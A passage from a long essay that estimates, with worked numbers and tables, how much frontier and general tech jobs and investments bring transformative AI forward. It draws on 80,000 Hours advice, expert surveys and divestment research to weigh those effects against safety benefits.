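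The notes give no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how the two considerations trade off. Suppose that pandemics, wars and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and that advanced AI would remove them. Delaying AI by a year then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the extra year of preparation lowers the risk from AI by a full percentage point, as in the illustration at the start, the delay prevents about ten times as much risk as it adds. If the extra year lowers that risk by only 0.05 points, the delay increases the total risk.

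Christiano also thought that a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce the risks from AI by entering the field, even if the money sped up progress, because the funder might push the field in a safer direction. Some people at frontier companies can offset the harm of speeding up AI in the same way. The database engineer speeds it up far less, but she has hardly any chance to offset that harm, because her choice of employer won't make anyone at the frontier more careful.

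These notes briefly summarize one researcher's views in 2015. They are good evidence that a person who took the risks seriously could be unsure whether faster progress was bad, but weak evidence about whether it does more harm than good now.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is capability that people could quickly get from existing resources but haven't yet. Christiano used the idea to defend his work on human feedback. He argued that without such work, people would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Conjecture also quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who argues against deliberately slowing AI down. He argues that if computing power and algorithms improve in the meantime, a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) could take over more easily when it arrived.

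Suppose frontier companies stop enlarging their training runs for two years, while the computing power available for training keeps quadrupling every year. When they start again, they can train a model with 16 times the compute of the last one. If they had never stopped, they would have trained a model with four times the compute after the first year, and researchers and governments would have had a year to learn from it. If compute were all that mattered, the 16-fold model would arrive on the same date in both cases, and the pause would only have taken away that year of warning.

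In practice, developers also learn from each training run, so a pause would probably delay transformative AI somewhat, though by less than its own length. The argument also works only if something accumulates during the pause. If chip production slowed too, the jump afterwards would be much smaller. A participant in the 2013 discussion illustrated this point with the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but never finished it. If he had built it, people would have started programming far earlier and might have studied safe AI long before powerful hardware existed.

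An overhang therefore has different implications for different jobs. If the database engineer doesn't do her work, almost nothing accumulates for a frontier company to use later. If application firms hold back, the public may keep underestimating models as they improve. Someone who makes more chips while frontier developers are pausing makes the jump larger.

Conjecture replies that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering a new capability. Progress was slower, for example, when few people knew about chain-of-thought prompting. When someone draws out a capability early, developers also build it into later models sooner.

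Conjecture's second point is that we have no theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, so something harmless in one model may be dangerous in its successor. It compares each advance to rolling a die whose odds keep getting worse. On this view, it is reckless to get everything we can from present methods as soon as possible.

Conjecture is also suspicious of how people come to believe arguments for speeding up AI. People who make AI more capable gain money and prestige, so they are likely to find plausible reasons for doing it, and any group can go ahead without asking the others. Conjecture therefore wants the case for speeding up to be overwhelming before anyone acts on it.

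The reply works against the claim that using up an overhang has no downside. It is weaker against the claim about abruptness, because a slower path can still end in a bigger jump. Suspicion about motives is a good reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that overhangs are harmless. ChatGPT alerted the public to what language models could do, but by Christiano's own estimate it also brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The overhang argument justifies that speedup only if people used the warning to reduce the risk by more than those extra weeks would have.

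### Half a billion dollars for a day

A short calculation on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, puts a price on one day's delay. It starts from an estimate by GiveWell, the charity evaluator, that another $300 million would save about 30,000 lives. That is $10,000 a life, or very roughly 50 cents for each day of life. The calculation then assumes that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. If it arrives a day later, everyone who would have died gets one more day:

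10 per cent × 10 billion life-days × $0.50 = $0.5 billion

The estimate of $0.5 billion of harm for each day that transformative AI arrives earlier assumes ten billion people. The actual population is about eight billion, which would make it $0.4 billion, but the estimate is meant only as a rough order of magnitude. At $0.5 billion a day, each second does about $5,800 of harm. The general engineer, whose five years of work bring transformative AI 2.6 seconds closer, therefore does about $15,000 of harm, and the frontier engineer, who brings it 26 minutes closer, does about $9 million.

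A reader objected that fifty cents for a day of life reflects how cheaply some charities can save lives, while people in rich countries often spend thousands of dollars to extend a life by a day. At $1,000 a day of life, the same delay would be worth $1 trillion. The reader also noted that no existing project can turn $500 million into a day's delay.

The calculation's omissions matter more than the price, because some of them can reverse the sign of the result. One omission is the delay to AI's benefits. In the 90 per cent of cases where AI goes well, a day's delay means one more day of life as it is now and, if lifespans don't change, one fewer day of the better life afterwards. The author thought this negligible compared with the risk of dying. But it affects nine times as many people, so the two effects cancel if successful AI makes each day 11 per cent better. If it makes each day twice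 as good, the delay costs $4.5 billion and gains $0.5 billion.

Successful AI might also keep people alive. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at about 170,000 a day. If successful AI would have prevented all of them, then at 50 cents a day the delay does more harm than good if each of those people would have gained more than about 18 years of life.

The calculation also omits any effect of delay on the chance of extinction, which it holds at 10 per cent. The author suspected that a delay would lower that chance by giving people time to reflect and safety research time to develop. If everyone has about 20,000 days left to live, as GiveWell's figures imply, and successful AI would double the value of each day, a delay breaks even when each extra year lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

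Counting future generations makes this change in risk matter far more, because they would never exist if AI killed everyone but would lose almost nothing if it arrived a day later. If there would be ten future people for every person now alive, the break-even reduction in risk falls to about 0.07 percentage points per year of delay. If delay doesn't change the risk, counting future people adds almost nothing to the value of a day's difference in arrival.

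The table shows how the result changes. All the assumptions after the first row are invented.

| Assumptions | Value of one day's delay |
|---|---|
| The original calculation | +$0.5 billion |
| Successful AI makes each day of life 11 per cent better | About zero |
| Successful AI makes each day twice as good | −$4 billion |
| Twice as good, and a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point | +$1.5 billion |
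| The same, with ten future people for each person alive | +$56 billion |
| Twice as good, and a year's delay raises the chance by one point, counting only people now alive | −$9.5 billion |

So the half-billion figure isn't a cautious minimum. Under the third row's assumptions, the general engineer's 2.6 seconds would do about $120,000 of good. For people who give much weight to future generations, the first three rows matter little, and almost everything depends on whether delay makes AI safer or more dangerous.

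### Whether general work helps people prepare

General work also has other benefits. Better databases help scientists find new drugs, security software protects secrets, and forecasting tools help officials plan. Frontier work can produce the same benefits by making models more capable, but this also speeds up advanced AI. We need to ask whether general work speeds up preparation for advanced AI more than it speeds up AI itself.

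Suppose transformative AI is 10 years away and preparing for it will take 15, so people will be two-thirds ready when it arrives. A tool that speeds up both AI development and preparation by one per cent still leaves them two-thirds ready, but slightly earlier. If the tool speeds up only AI development by one per cent, readiness falls from 66.7 to 66.0 per cent. If it speeds up AI development by one per cent and preparation by two, readiness rises to 67.3 per cent.

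Rob Bensinger, another participant in the 2013 discussion, set a stricter standard. He thought that even an innovation that sped up friendly AI twice as much as AI in general would probably be a bad idea, unless friendly AI couldn't do without it. He added that the safety field was so small that even a modest absolute gain in money or talent could matter a lot to it. His standard makes sense if some preparation, such as passing a law or negotiating a treaty, takes just as long with better software. If half of all preparation is like this, a tool that speeds up the other half by two per cent speeds up the whole by only one per cent, which just matches a one per cent speedup in AI.

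Security software probably has the best chance of meeting the standard. If a rival steals a leading model, it catches up without doing the research, and the leader has less time for caution. Preventing the theft reduces that pressure and does little to help frontier developers make models more capable. Security software still speeds up AI somewhat, since companies with better security may feel able to use AI agents more widely.

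Tools for biology could also help if they lead to better vaccines and lower the risk from pandemics, which would weaken one of the reasons Christiano gave for wanting advanced AI sooner. Forecasting tools are harder to judge, because a convincing forecast of rapid progress may prompt a government to prepare but may also prompt investors to buy more chips. A database that retailers use to track their stock seems to have very little effect either way.

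Nobody has measured these effects, and a safety benefit is easy to imagine for almost any product. Yudkowsky's warning about counting only one side applies here too. An engineer who says her work helps people prepare should be able to say who will use it for that purpose.

### Early days and late days

An engineer who delays transformative AI by a day gives the world one more day before it arrives, whichever year she worked in, but the year determines which stage of development lasts longer. People spend the extra day with 2026's models if progress is slower in 2026, and with nearly transformative models if it is slower just before transformative AI arrives.

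An extra day shortly before advanced AI arrives is probably worth more than one earlier on. Safety researchers can use the later day to test systems much like the ones that worry them, and may have capable AI to help. Governments are also more likely to act on a danger they can see. The last stage may be short, and one more day adds one per cent to a final stage of 100 days but only about 0.05 per cent to a stage of five years. The size of the safety field doesn't favour either day, since the total time before arrival is the same in both cases.

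An extra day late in development, when nearly transformative models exist, is worth more than an earlier one only if researchers can study the models and the companies use the time to make them safer. If Yudkowsky is right that safety needs long chains of theory, that work gains as much from an early day as from a late one. Prolonging the late stage could also be dangerous, because people are more exposed to theft and misuse while such models exist. A company that waits with one may also lose its lead to a less careful rival.

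This probably widens the gap between frontier and general work. A frontier engineer can directly affect the last few months before transformative AI, whereas most general work reaches the frontier slowly, through beginners who gain experience or factories that take years to build. Christiano made a related point in 2013 by asking whether the main effect of economic progress in 1600 was on how AI research is organised. The further work is from transformative AI, the more its other effects on the world matter.

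### The 2026 dispute over pace

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

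The evaluators don't delay anything by themselves, though they may find reasons for a delay. The other two steps could cause one, but that depends on what rivals do. If one company slows down by itself, its customers and researchers may go elsewhere, so transformative AI arrives only slightly later and the company has less of a lead to use for safety work. A slowdown that all the leading developers join avoids most of this loss.

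Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Delaying a release gives outsiders more time before they face a new model, but the company's own researchers may keep using it. Transformative AI may then arrive just as soon, and the public will know less about how close it is.

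An agreement to limit training runs could also leave an overhang if chips and data kept accumulating. General work that adds to either would make the jump in capabilities bigger once the limit ended, even though it had no effect on the arrival date while the limit held. Ordinary database work would add very little to that jump.

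## Using the estimates to choose a job

The most detailed published advice on whether to take a frontier AI job comes from 80,000 Hours, whose recommendation is "it's complicated". The advice relies mainly on expert opinion and doesn't estimate by how many minutes each job speeds up advanced AI.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours thinks a few kinds of job inside frontier companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk from AI. These include AI safety research, some AI governance research, writing a company's rules for releasing models, and security work that stops thieves from copying the models. 80,000 Hours also thinks people can do good in these jobs even if the company as a whole makes the world more dangerous.

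It advises readers to avoid nearly all the other jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. These jobs include engineering work that makes models more powerful, as well as sales, marketing, design, fundraising, personnel and operations, which speed the company up by helping it succeed. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if speeding up transformative AI is one of its primary effects, though it allows exceptions.

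It expects technical jobs that enlarge training runs to speed up transformative AI the most, and those that adapt finished models or build applications to speed it up less. It lists ordinary AI product companies among the alternatives to a frontier job, provided they don't advance the frontier. It also says people can learn useful skills as software engineers at large technology firms, but a footnote extends many of its concerns to AI work at Apple and Amazon and to makers of AI hardware such as Nvidia. By this advice, the database engineer can keep her job, but a designer of AI chips should consider the decision about as carefully as someone joining OpenAI.

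In June 2023, 80,000 Hours gave milder advice. It thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It warned against fewer kinds of work: marketing, commercialisation, fundraising and making very large models cheaper to train.

In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the article because events had made it more worried about frontier companies. The new version describes several such events at OpenAI. The board dismissed Sam Altman, who regained control and replaced the board. Senior safety researchers resigned, reportedly because the company had not given them the computing power it had promised. OpenAI had also used financial pressure to stop departing staff from criticising it. These events are reasons to trust OpenAI less, but they don't change how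 much one engineer speeds it up.

The organisation's advice has since become much more urgent. According to a summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Rob Wiblin, who presents its podcast, told staff at AI laboratories in October 2026 to ask whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) or make it less dangerous, and to move immediately if it wasn't. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, dated 30 November, his colleague Rodriguez asked people in other fields to apply for safety jobs before Christmas.

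Rodriguez relays grantmaker Claire Zabel's view that most people should now influence AI companies from inside or outside, influence policy that can change quickly, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Rodriguez discloses that Zabel's employer is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. Rodriguez addresses people who think superintelligence might be only a year or two away, and her case is weaker for anyone who expects it much later.

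### Eleven experts who disagree

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take jobs that also advance AI capabilities. Eleven answered, all before the June 2023 review. Their answers fall roughly into four groups.

| Answer | Experts | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away, with narrow exceptions | 3 | Nobody has an adequate plan for controlling AGI, and safety research needs the time |
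| Be sceptical by default, but judge each project | 2 | Some projects bring a large benefit, and the harm depends on what the work is and who learns of it |
| It depends on the job or the field | 3 | Junior staff learn a lot and add little; some safety research also advances capabilities |
| Usually acceptable, or even good | 3 | One more person adds little and may make the company or the field more careful |

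80,000 Hours asked people it knew held a range of views, and half of them didn't answer, so we can't tell from the answers which opinion is most common. Averaging them would give something like "be cautious", which none of the most confident experts would accept. One of them thinks capabilities work mainly hastens the destruction of everything, while another thinks doing it at a large company can be good on balance.

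Part of the disagreement is about how much one person matters. An expert in the most favourable group gave the estimate of one extra researcher in 6,000, and another in that group called the effect of one engineer usually small. An opponent argued that top researchers account for large amounts of progress on their own. Both sides could be right, since the favourable experts had a typical recruit in mind and the opponent had the best ones in mind. If so, the case against taking the job is stronger for better applicants.

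The experts also disagree about how scarce time is. One opponent imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. If humanity survives for only five years after building AGI, researchers can do only half the work in those years, so they must do the other half before AGI arrives, which takes ten years. The expert who gave the 1/6,000 figure thought the benefit of having safety-minded people in good positions later would far outweigh the loss of some time now.

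Another expert thought the outcome depends mostly on whether the leading companies can trust one another enough to agree on rules. On this view, an employee's work on capabilities is probably worthwhile if she honestly lowers by 1 per cent one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it, but a reduction of 0.1 per cent might be too small. Few engineers could judge whether they are having such an effect, and the expert advised anyone who can't to stay out of capabilities research.

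The experts disagreed much less about general work. Three discussed work away from the frontier, and none objected to all of it. One thought that applying machine learning to a practical problem needs less scrutiny, because its main effects are probably on that problem and on what the worker learns. Another found basic capabilities work at a small laboratory acceptable if it doesn't advance the state of the art. One of the strongest opponents recommended jobs at companies that stay away from the frontier, but only if they publish no research, release no code and don't draw more people into the field, which would allow working at the trading firm but not maintaining PyTorch.

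### The case against joining, and the replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that only some hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he tells listeners not to be one of them. He says they could learn about AI almost anywhere else while contributing "orders of magnitude less" to the danger. The ratio of 600 in the earlier example is nearly three orders of magnitude, but it rests on assumed figures and Mowshowitz gave no calculation, so neither estimate confirms the other.

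Mowshowitz thinks it is acceptable to take a safety job at a company if the applicant has checked its safety work. He also thinks a person can reasonably consider working at Anthropic if she would quit as soon as it asked her to do something harmful. He calls himself a moderate because some people he respects think nobody should build AI products at all. Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that people whose career advice is usually sound are "all across the map" on this question. Some of them think it would be insane not to take almost any job at these companies.

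Other opponents reject even the safety jobs. They argue that companies use safety research commercially, as OpenAI did with human feedback, and as an excuse to keep building larger models. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complains that 80,000 Hours has advertised jobs at these companies that look more like lobbying or engineering support than safety research. Staff at 80,000 Hours say their policy is not to advertise capabilities jobs there.

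These opponents advise against bringing superintelligence closer, but they think people who make other useful things, including ordinary software, can earn a living with a clear conscience. Large technology companies are harder to classify. One participant in the debate suggested avoiding only their AI divisions, but doubted that an engineer elsewhere in such a company would want to build a career while avoiding AI work.

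#### Influence from inside

Opponents doubt that a new employee could change what a frontier company does. Companies keep their most important secrets among senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. Even if she persuades her company to slow down, a more reckless rival may determine how fast AI advances.

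Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* is more hopeful. He thinks pressure from staff and outsiders has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because companies are afraid of losing people they need. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. But Wiblin also describes how OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and, by their account, gave each a different reason. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust but wouldn't say exactly what it was. Staff have evidently changed some policies, but these cases don't show that they can slow frontier research.

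Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that too many AI companies don't want to slow down or don't believe in the risks. He therefore rejects the idea that they all keep going only because of each other. If he is right, an engineer who turns down a careful company does little to slow the rest. Her work there would also speed up the frontier less, because the company's rivals would reach the same point at about the same time without her. Karnofsky's job gives him a reason to want this to be true, and so does his marriage to Anthropic's president.

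One supporter of safety jobs suggested that a single employee might raise a company's chance of building safe superintelligence from 20 to 20.01 per cent. A critic answered that nonprofit researchers might have an 80 per cent chance if they had enough time, and that the employee's work might take some of that time away. Suppose the two chances are independent and one success is enough. The company's success then matters only in the 20 per cent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so its gain of 0.01 percentage points raises the overall chance by 0.002 points. A drop of 0.0025 points in the nonprofits' chance would cancel that gain.

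The date shift can help to settle this. If losing a year would lower the nonprofits' chance of success by one percentage point, losing 26 minutes would lower it by 0.00005 points, a fiftieth of the loss needed to cancel the gain. On these figures, the supporter's gain therefore outweighs the loss. A gain of 0.01 points is a lot for one person, since 8,000 such employees would raise the company's chance of success from 20 to 100 per cent, but she would need only a fiftieth of that gain to break even.

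#### Skills gained

80,000 Hours thinks that, for many people, a job at a frontier AI company is among the best preparations for a career in AI safety. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that former employees generally raise money for start-ups easily and that many people respect their opinions. Opponents reply that anyone who can get such a job can probably already do good research elsewhere, and that frontier companies offer little mentoring.

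Mowshowitz objects that the job changes the person. He thinks people who spend years building a reputation at a company often leave with different priorities, so they may never use their skills for the purpose that justified acquiring them. Several of the anonymous experts shared this worry. One expert would not be surprised if a new recruit made friends with AI researchers, came to admire the models and ended up thinking the risk overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced her at the start. That expert still favoured taking such a job to learn, as long as the recruit stayed friends with people who worry about AI and kept reading about the risk.

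### The two jobs in dollars

At the earlier price of $0.5 billion per day of speedup, five years of work does about $15,000 of harm for the general engineer and about $9 million for the frontier engineer. Because that price is based on what an effective charity spends to save a life, each dollar donated to such a charity offsets a dollar of harm.

OpenAI has offered between $295,000 and $445,000 a year for a safety researcher, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent*. Suppose the frontier engineer earns $370,000, the middle of that range, and the general engineer earns $150,000. The general engineer gives away a tenth of her pay, or $75,000 over five years. The frontier engineer gives the same amount plus half of the extra $220,000 she earns each year, or $625,000 over five years.

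Each cell in the table gives the value of the date shift, followed by the total after donations.

| Assumptions | Frontier engineer | General engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −$9 million; −$8.4 million | −$15,000; +$60,000 |
| Tenfold gap, because general work does more | −$9 million; −$8.4 million | −$900,000; −$825,000 |
| Tenfold gap, because frontier work does less | −$150,000; +$475,000 | −$15,000; +$60,000 |
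| A day worth a tenth as much | −$900,000; −$275,000 | −$1,500; +$73,500 |
| Earlier arrival is good, by the original amount | +$9 million; +$9.6 million | +$15,000; +$90,000 |

With the original figures, the general engineer could offset the harm from her job by donating $3,000 a year. The frontier engineer would have to donate $1.8 million a year, several times her salary. The ratio between the jobs' harms is not enough to choose between them, because the two rows with a tenfold gap favor different jobs. If the gap is that small because general work does more harm than assumed, the general job is still better, but the engineer's donations no longer offset its harm. If frontier work instead does less harm than assumed, the frontier job is better because of that engineer's larger donations.

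Safety work could be worth far more than donations. At $10,000 a life, the extinction of ten billion people would cost $100 trillion, so an employee could offset $9 million of harm by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 11 million. Suppose 10,000 safety researchers together lower it by one percentage point over five years. Each would do $100 million of good on average. A frontier engineer who spent one day a week on equally useful work would do $20 million.

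But this counts only changes in the risk that safety research causes. If losing a year of preparation also raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the frontier engineer's 26 minutes cause another $50 million of harm, bringing the total to $59 million. One day a week of safety work no longer makes up for that harm, though full-time safety work still would. The general engineer's harm rises to about $98,000, somewhat more than she donates.

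The skills the engineer gains at a frontier company will help with safety work only if she moves into it and transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Suppose five years at the company would make her 10 per cent better at full-time safety work during the next five years, and that this improvement is worth $10 million if both conditions are met. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of being met, independently of the other, the expected value is $2.5 million.

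Rodriguez gives a more extreme example, in which only a year remains and changing fields takes three months. That leaves a person nine months to be useful, and waiting one more month wastes more than a tenth of them. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns against any plan that would take too long if the crucial events come in 2027, and against any plan with no fallback if they come later. An engineer who justifies a frontier job entirely by the safety work she will do in 2032 has the first kind of plan.

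### Refusing whatever the numbers say

Some people would turn down a frontier job even if the calculation favoured it. *Selling out to AI companies is bad* states this position. The best argument for it is that an engineer can't fairly judge an estimate that would justify taking a $370,000 salary. The inputs are so uncertain that she could find plausible values to support almost any job, and a firm rule protects her from doing so. The people AI endangers also haven't agreed to the risk, and she doesn't get their permission by donating to save other people's lives.

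A rule against contributing at all would go too far, because it would forbid even work that speeds up advanced AI by 2.6 seconds. The rule has to depend on something other than the size of the contribution, such as the purpose of the work. A frontier company pays its engineer to advance the frontier, while a database firm's purpose doesn't depend on frontier companies using its product. 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb about primary effects makes much the same distinction.

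The best objection to the rule is that refusing a job can also do harm. 80,000 Hours observed in 2023 that many value systems treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. If a researcher could lower the risk by taking the job, refusing it would keep her from contributing to harm but leave other people in more danger. This argument supports safety jobs better than capabilities jobs, where the benefit would have to come from influence or later work. 80,000 Hours is wary of taking a harmful job in order to do good later, because people can use that reasoning to excuse unethical acts, but it doesn't say the reasoning is always wrong.

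### The effect on colleagues

An engineer's refusal may persuade others to refuse. One of the anonymous opponents argued that when conscientious people take capabilities jobs, they weaken the message that others send by staying away. If each refusal led to an average of 0.5 more, and those led to further refusals at the same rate, the total effect would be double that of the first refusal. If Wiblin is right that companies are afraid of losing staff, they would probably notice a pattern of refusals.

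The case for joining is that an employee can influence colleagues who would never listen to an outsider. One of the favourable experts recommended spending at least 95 per cent of working time on doing the job well and the rest on questioning what the company does, because criticism from a high performer carries more weight. According to Rodriguez, Zabel thinks that how frontier employees speak up might matter more than anything else they do at work. Rodriguez adds that it matters only until AI can do their jobs.

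A famous researcher can have a large effect whether she takes or refuses a job at a frontier company, since its leaders might listen to her if she joined and other people would notice if she refused. A new graduate has little of either kind of influence, so the direct effect of her work should count for more in her decision. Influence hardly matters for the database engineer, because no one at a frontier company will notice where she works.

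### The ease of leaving

When an estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, it helps to be able to change jobs. Frontier companies often make this hard by paying staff more if they stay for several years. 80,000 Hours says this leads some people to stay longer than they think they should. In 2023 it recommended having enough savings to live on for 6 to 12 months. The discussion of *Selling out to AI companies is bad* also suggests living well below one's salary, keeping friends outside the company, and announcing in advance what would make one resign. Sceptics answer that people greatly underestimate how hard it is to keep their values while working at some of the world's most valuable companies. If they are right, an employee may no longer want to leave by the time they have reason to.

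Being able to leave matters in general work too, because a firm can move towards the frontier. Suppose the general engineer's job has a one in 100 chance of becoming frontier engineering after two years, as some jobs at Cursor did. If she stays for the remaining three years, she does about $5.4 million of harm at the original price, compared with $0.9 million if she leaves within six months. Being unable to leave therefore adds $4.5 million of harm in one case out of 100, or $45,000 on average, which is three times the harm of the general job itself.

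### What to ask a general technology employer

An applicant can learn much of what she needs by asking a few questions at the interview. Some apply the earlier tests for classifying a firm, and the rest are about what might change after she joins.

| Question | Answer that brings the job closer to frontier work |
|---|---|
| Which frontier developers use what this team makes, and for what? | They use it to train their largest models, not just to keep their accounts |
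| What would they do if you stopped supplying it? | They would lose weeks or months, because nobody else makes anything similar |
| Which customers account for last year's growth? | Mostly frontier developers |
| What does the team publish or release as open source? | Methods or code that make large general models cheaper to train |
| Does the company train general models, or plan to? | Yes, or it has agreed to train one with a partner |
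| Does an AI division use this team's software or data? | Yes, and it helps to decide what the team builds next |
| Could you move me to another project without my agreement? | Yes, and some of the other projects are frontier work |

The last two questions matter most at a large technology company, which may have both a database team and a frontier laboratory. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risks to try for other roles instead, so a job title doesn't guarantee what the work will be.

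The interviewer may not know who uses the product, and may not be free to discuss a partnership or a sale. Engineers on the team can often say which customers ask for new features, which is a good clue to what a recruit would work on. Before signing, she should also ask how much pay she would lose by leaving after a year, and whether the contract would stop her from criticising the company afterwards. She should ask about customers and model training again every year, because the answers can change.

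## Using the estimates to choose an investment

The earlier estimates apply fairly directly to a $1 million investment in a start-up's funding round, because the start-up receives the money and can spend it on engineers or chips. Buying $1 million of Nvidia shares on the stock market gives Nvidia nothing, because the money goes to whoever sold the shares. That purchase can affect AI only if Nvidia acts differently because its share price or its shareholders have changed.

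### Buying shares from another investor

A company's cost of capital is the return investors require before they will finance it. If many investors sell a company's shares, the price falls until others want to buy them. The company then raises less money from each new share it issues, so it may drop projects that were barely worthwhile before. Buying shares has the opposite effect.

The size of the effect depends on how readily other investors take the other side of the trade. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculate the effect from the share of money that socially conscious investors control, the share of firms they avoid, and how closely the returns of avoided firms follow those of other firms. In the United States, such investors hold less than 2 per cent of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. Shares in the avoided firms rise and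 fall so closely with other shares that other investors need very little inducement to swap one for the other.

On these figures, selling raises the avoided firms' cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points, or $44,000 a year on $1 billion of financing. Using a trade group's much higher figure for socially conscious money raises the result to only 0.08 percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. Berk and van Binsbergen think such investors would need more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices changed little when firms entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows.

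Other evidence points to a larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a study in which firms with markedly worse social and environmental scores had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. That is hundreds of times the 0.44 basis points. But investors may demand a higher return from a coal company because it could face new taxes or lawsuits, so the gap doesn't show how much of these firms' higher cost of capital comes from people refusing to own the shares.

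Economists also disagree about how far a purchase moves prices. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the value of the whole stock market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. The estimate is based on changes in large institutions' holdings that general market conditions didn't explain. Many funds must keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so few can sell when others want to buy. When Gabaix and Koijen surveyed economists before releasing the paper, the median answer was that such a purchase has no effect.

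For a single company the effect is smaller, because investors can switch to similar shares. Most of the studies Gabaix and Koijen collect find that $1 of purchases adds between $0.70 and $2.50 to the company's value. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, also gets around $1 from a theory of how orders reach the market.

A rough conversion makes these results comparable with Berk and van Binsbergen's. Suppose a company pays out 3 per cent of its share price each year, and investors sell 2 per cent of its shares. If each $1 of shares sold lowers the company's market value by $1, the price falls by 2 per cent, and the same payout becomes 3.06 per cent of the new price. If expected growth stays the same, the cost of capital has risen by 6 basis points. For whole groups of similar shares, Gabaix and Koijen report multipliers close to 5. With a multiplier of 5, the price would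 fall by 10 per cent and the cost of capital would rise by about 33 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen's figure could therefore be too low by a factor of 10 or more. Even so, a rise of 33 basis points would stop only projects that were already close to being rejected.

A higher share price also has to lead to more spending. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) reviews the evidence and reports that share prices explain little of what firms invest after accounting for their underlying business prospects. Firms that depend on issuing shares respond more to their share price. Nvidia, which pays for its research out of sales, should therefore respond less than a listed AI company that regularly sells new shares to buy chips.

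Paul Christiano nevertheless thinks many people should invest less in harmful companies. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he argues that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective because it costs the investor so little. An investor who already has the portfolio that suits her best loses very little by changing it slightly. In a standard model of investment, selling a tenth of a holding costs her about a hundredth as much as selling all of it, but has a tenth of the effect on the company. The argument can hold even if divestment has a very small effect on the cost of capital, as long as the cost to the investor is smaller still. An interview published by 80,000 Hours likewise compares divestment with eating fewer animal products to reduce the number of animals that farmers raise.

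### Funding a company that needs money

A direct investment matters more, but only if the company would otherwise have gone without the money. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little because plenty of other investors will fund it. They recommend that socially conscious investors fund useful projects that would lose money, since nobody else will. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often other investors fund the projects that someone has refused.

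An investor who is worried about AI adds little money by joining a frontier company's popular funding round. Suppose she invests $1 million and the company would have found $900,000 of it elsewhere. Her net share is 0.1 if we count only that company, but the investors she displaced still have their $900,000. If they put a third of it into other frontier companies, her net share is 0.4. The calculation is the same as for displaced job applicants, except that investors can move money to a rival company in a day.

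An investor who finds an obscure start-up that everyone else has rejected has a net share near one. Whether that is worrying depends on what the start-up does. If it makes databases for dentists, her whole $1 million is additional funding, but hardly any of it goes towards frontier AI. If it has a new way to train large models, she may have started a frontier company. Early investors also tend to give advice, recruit staff and introduce customers, which can matter more to a five-person firm than the money.

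### What a million dollars does to the date

Christiano guesses that $10 billion of extra investment in one year brings AGI forward by less than a week. A million dollars is a ten-thousandth of $10 billion, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so by his guess $1 million brings AGI forward by at most about 60 seconds. Oliver Habryka guesses that investment in applications has a tenth of the effect, which would lower the limit to about 6 seconds for $1 million given to an application firm. Both limits depend on Christiano's guess of a week being right.

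The guess was based on total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Four technology companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. If the effect depends on the percentage by which investment rises, using $725 billion as the total reduces the 60 seconds to between 17 and 42 seconds. That total excludes every other company. With a total of $1 trillion, the range would be 12 to 30 seconds.

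The table applies a net share of 0.3 to the direct investments. The last row covers purchases of existing shares. It assumes that $1 of purchases adds $1 to the company's value and leads the company to invest two cents more. The two-cent figure is invented. This row doesn't need a net share because the price effect already allows for what other investors do.

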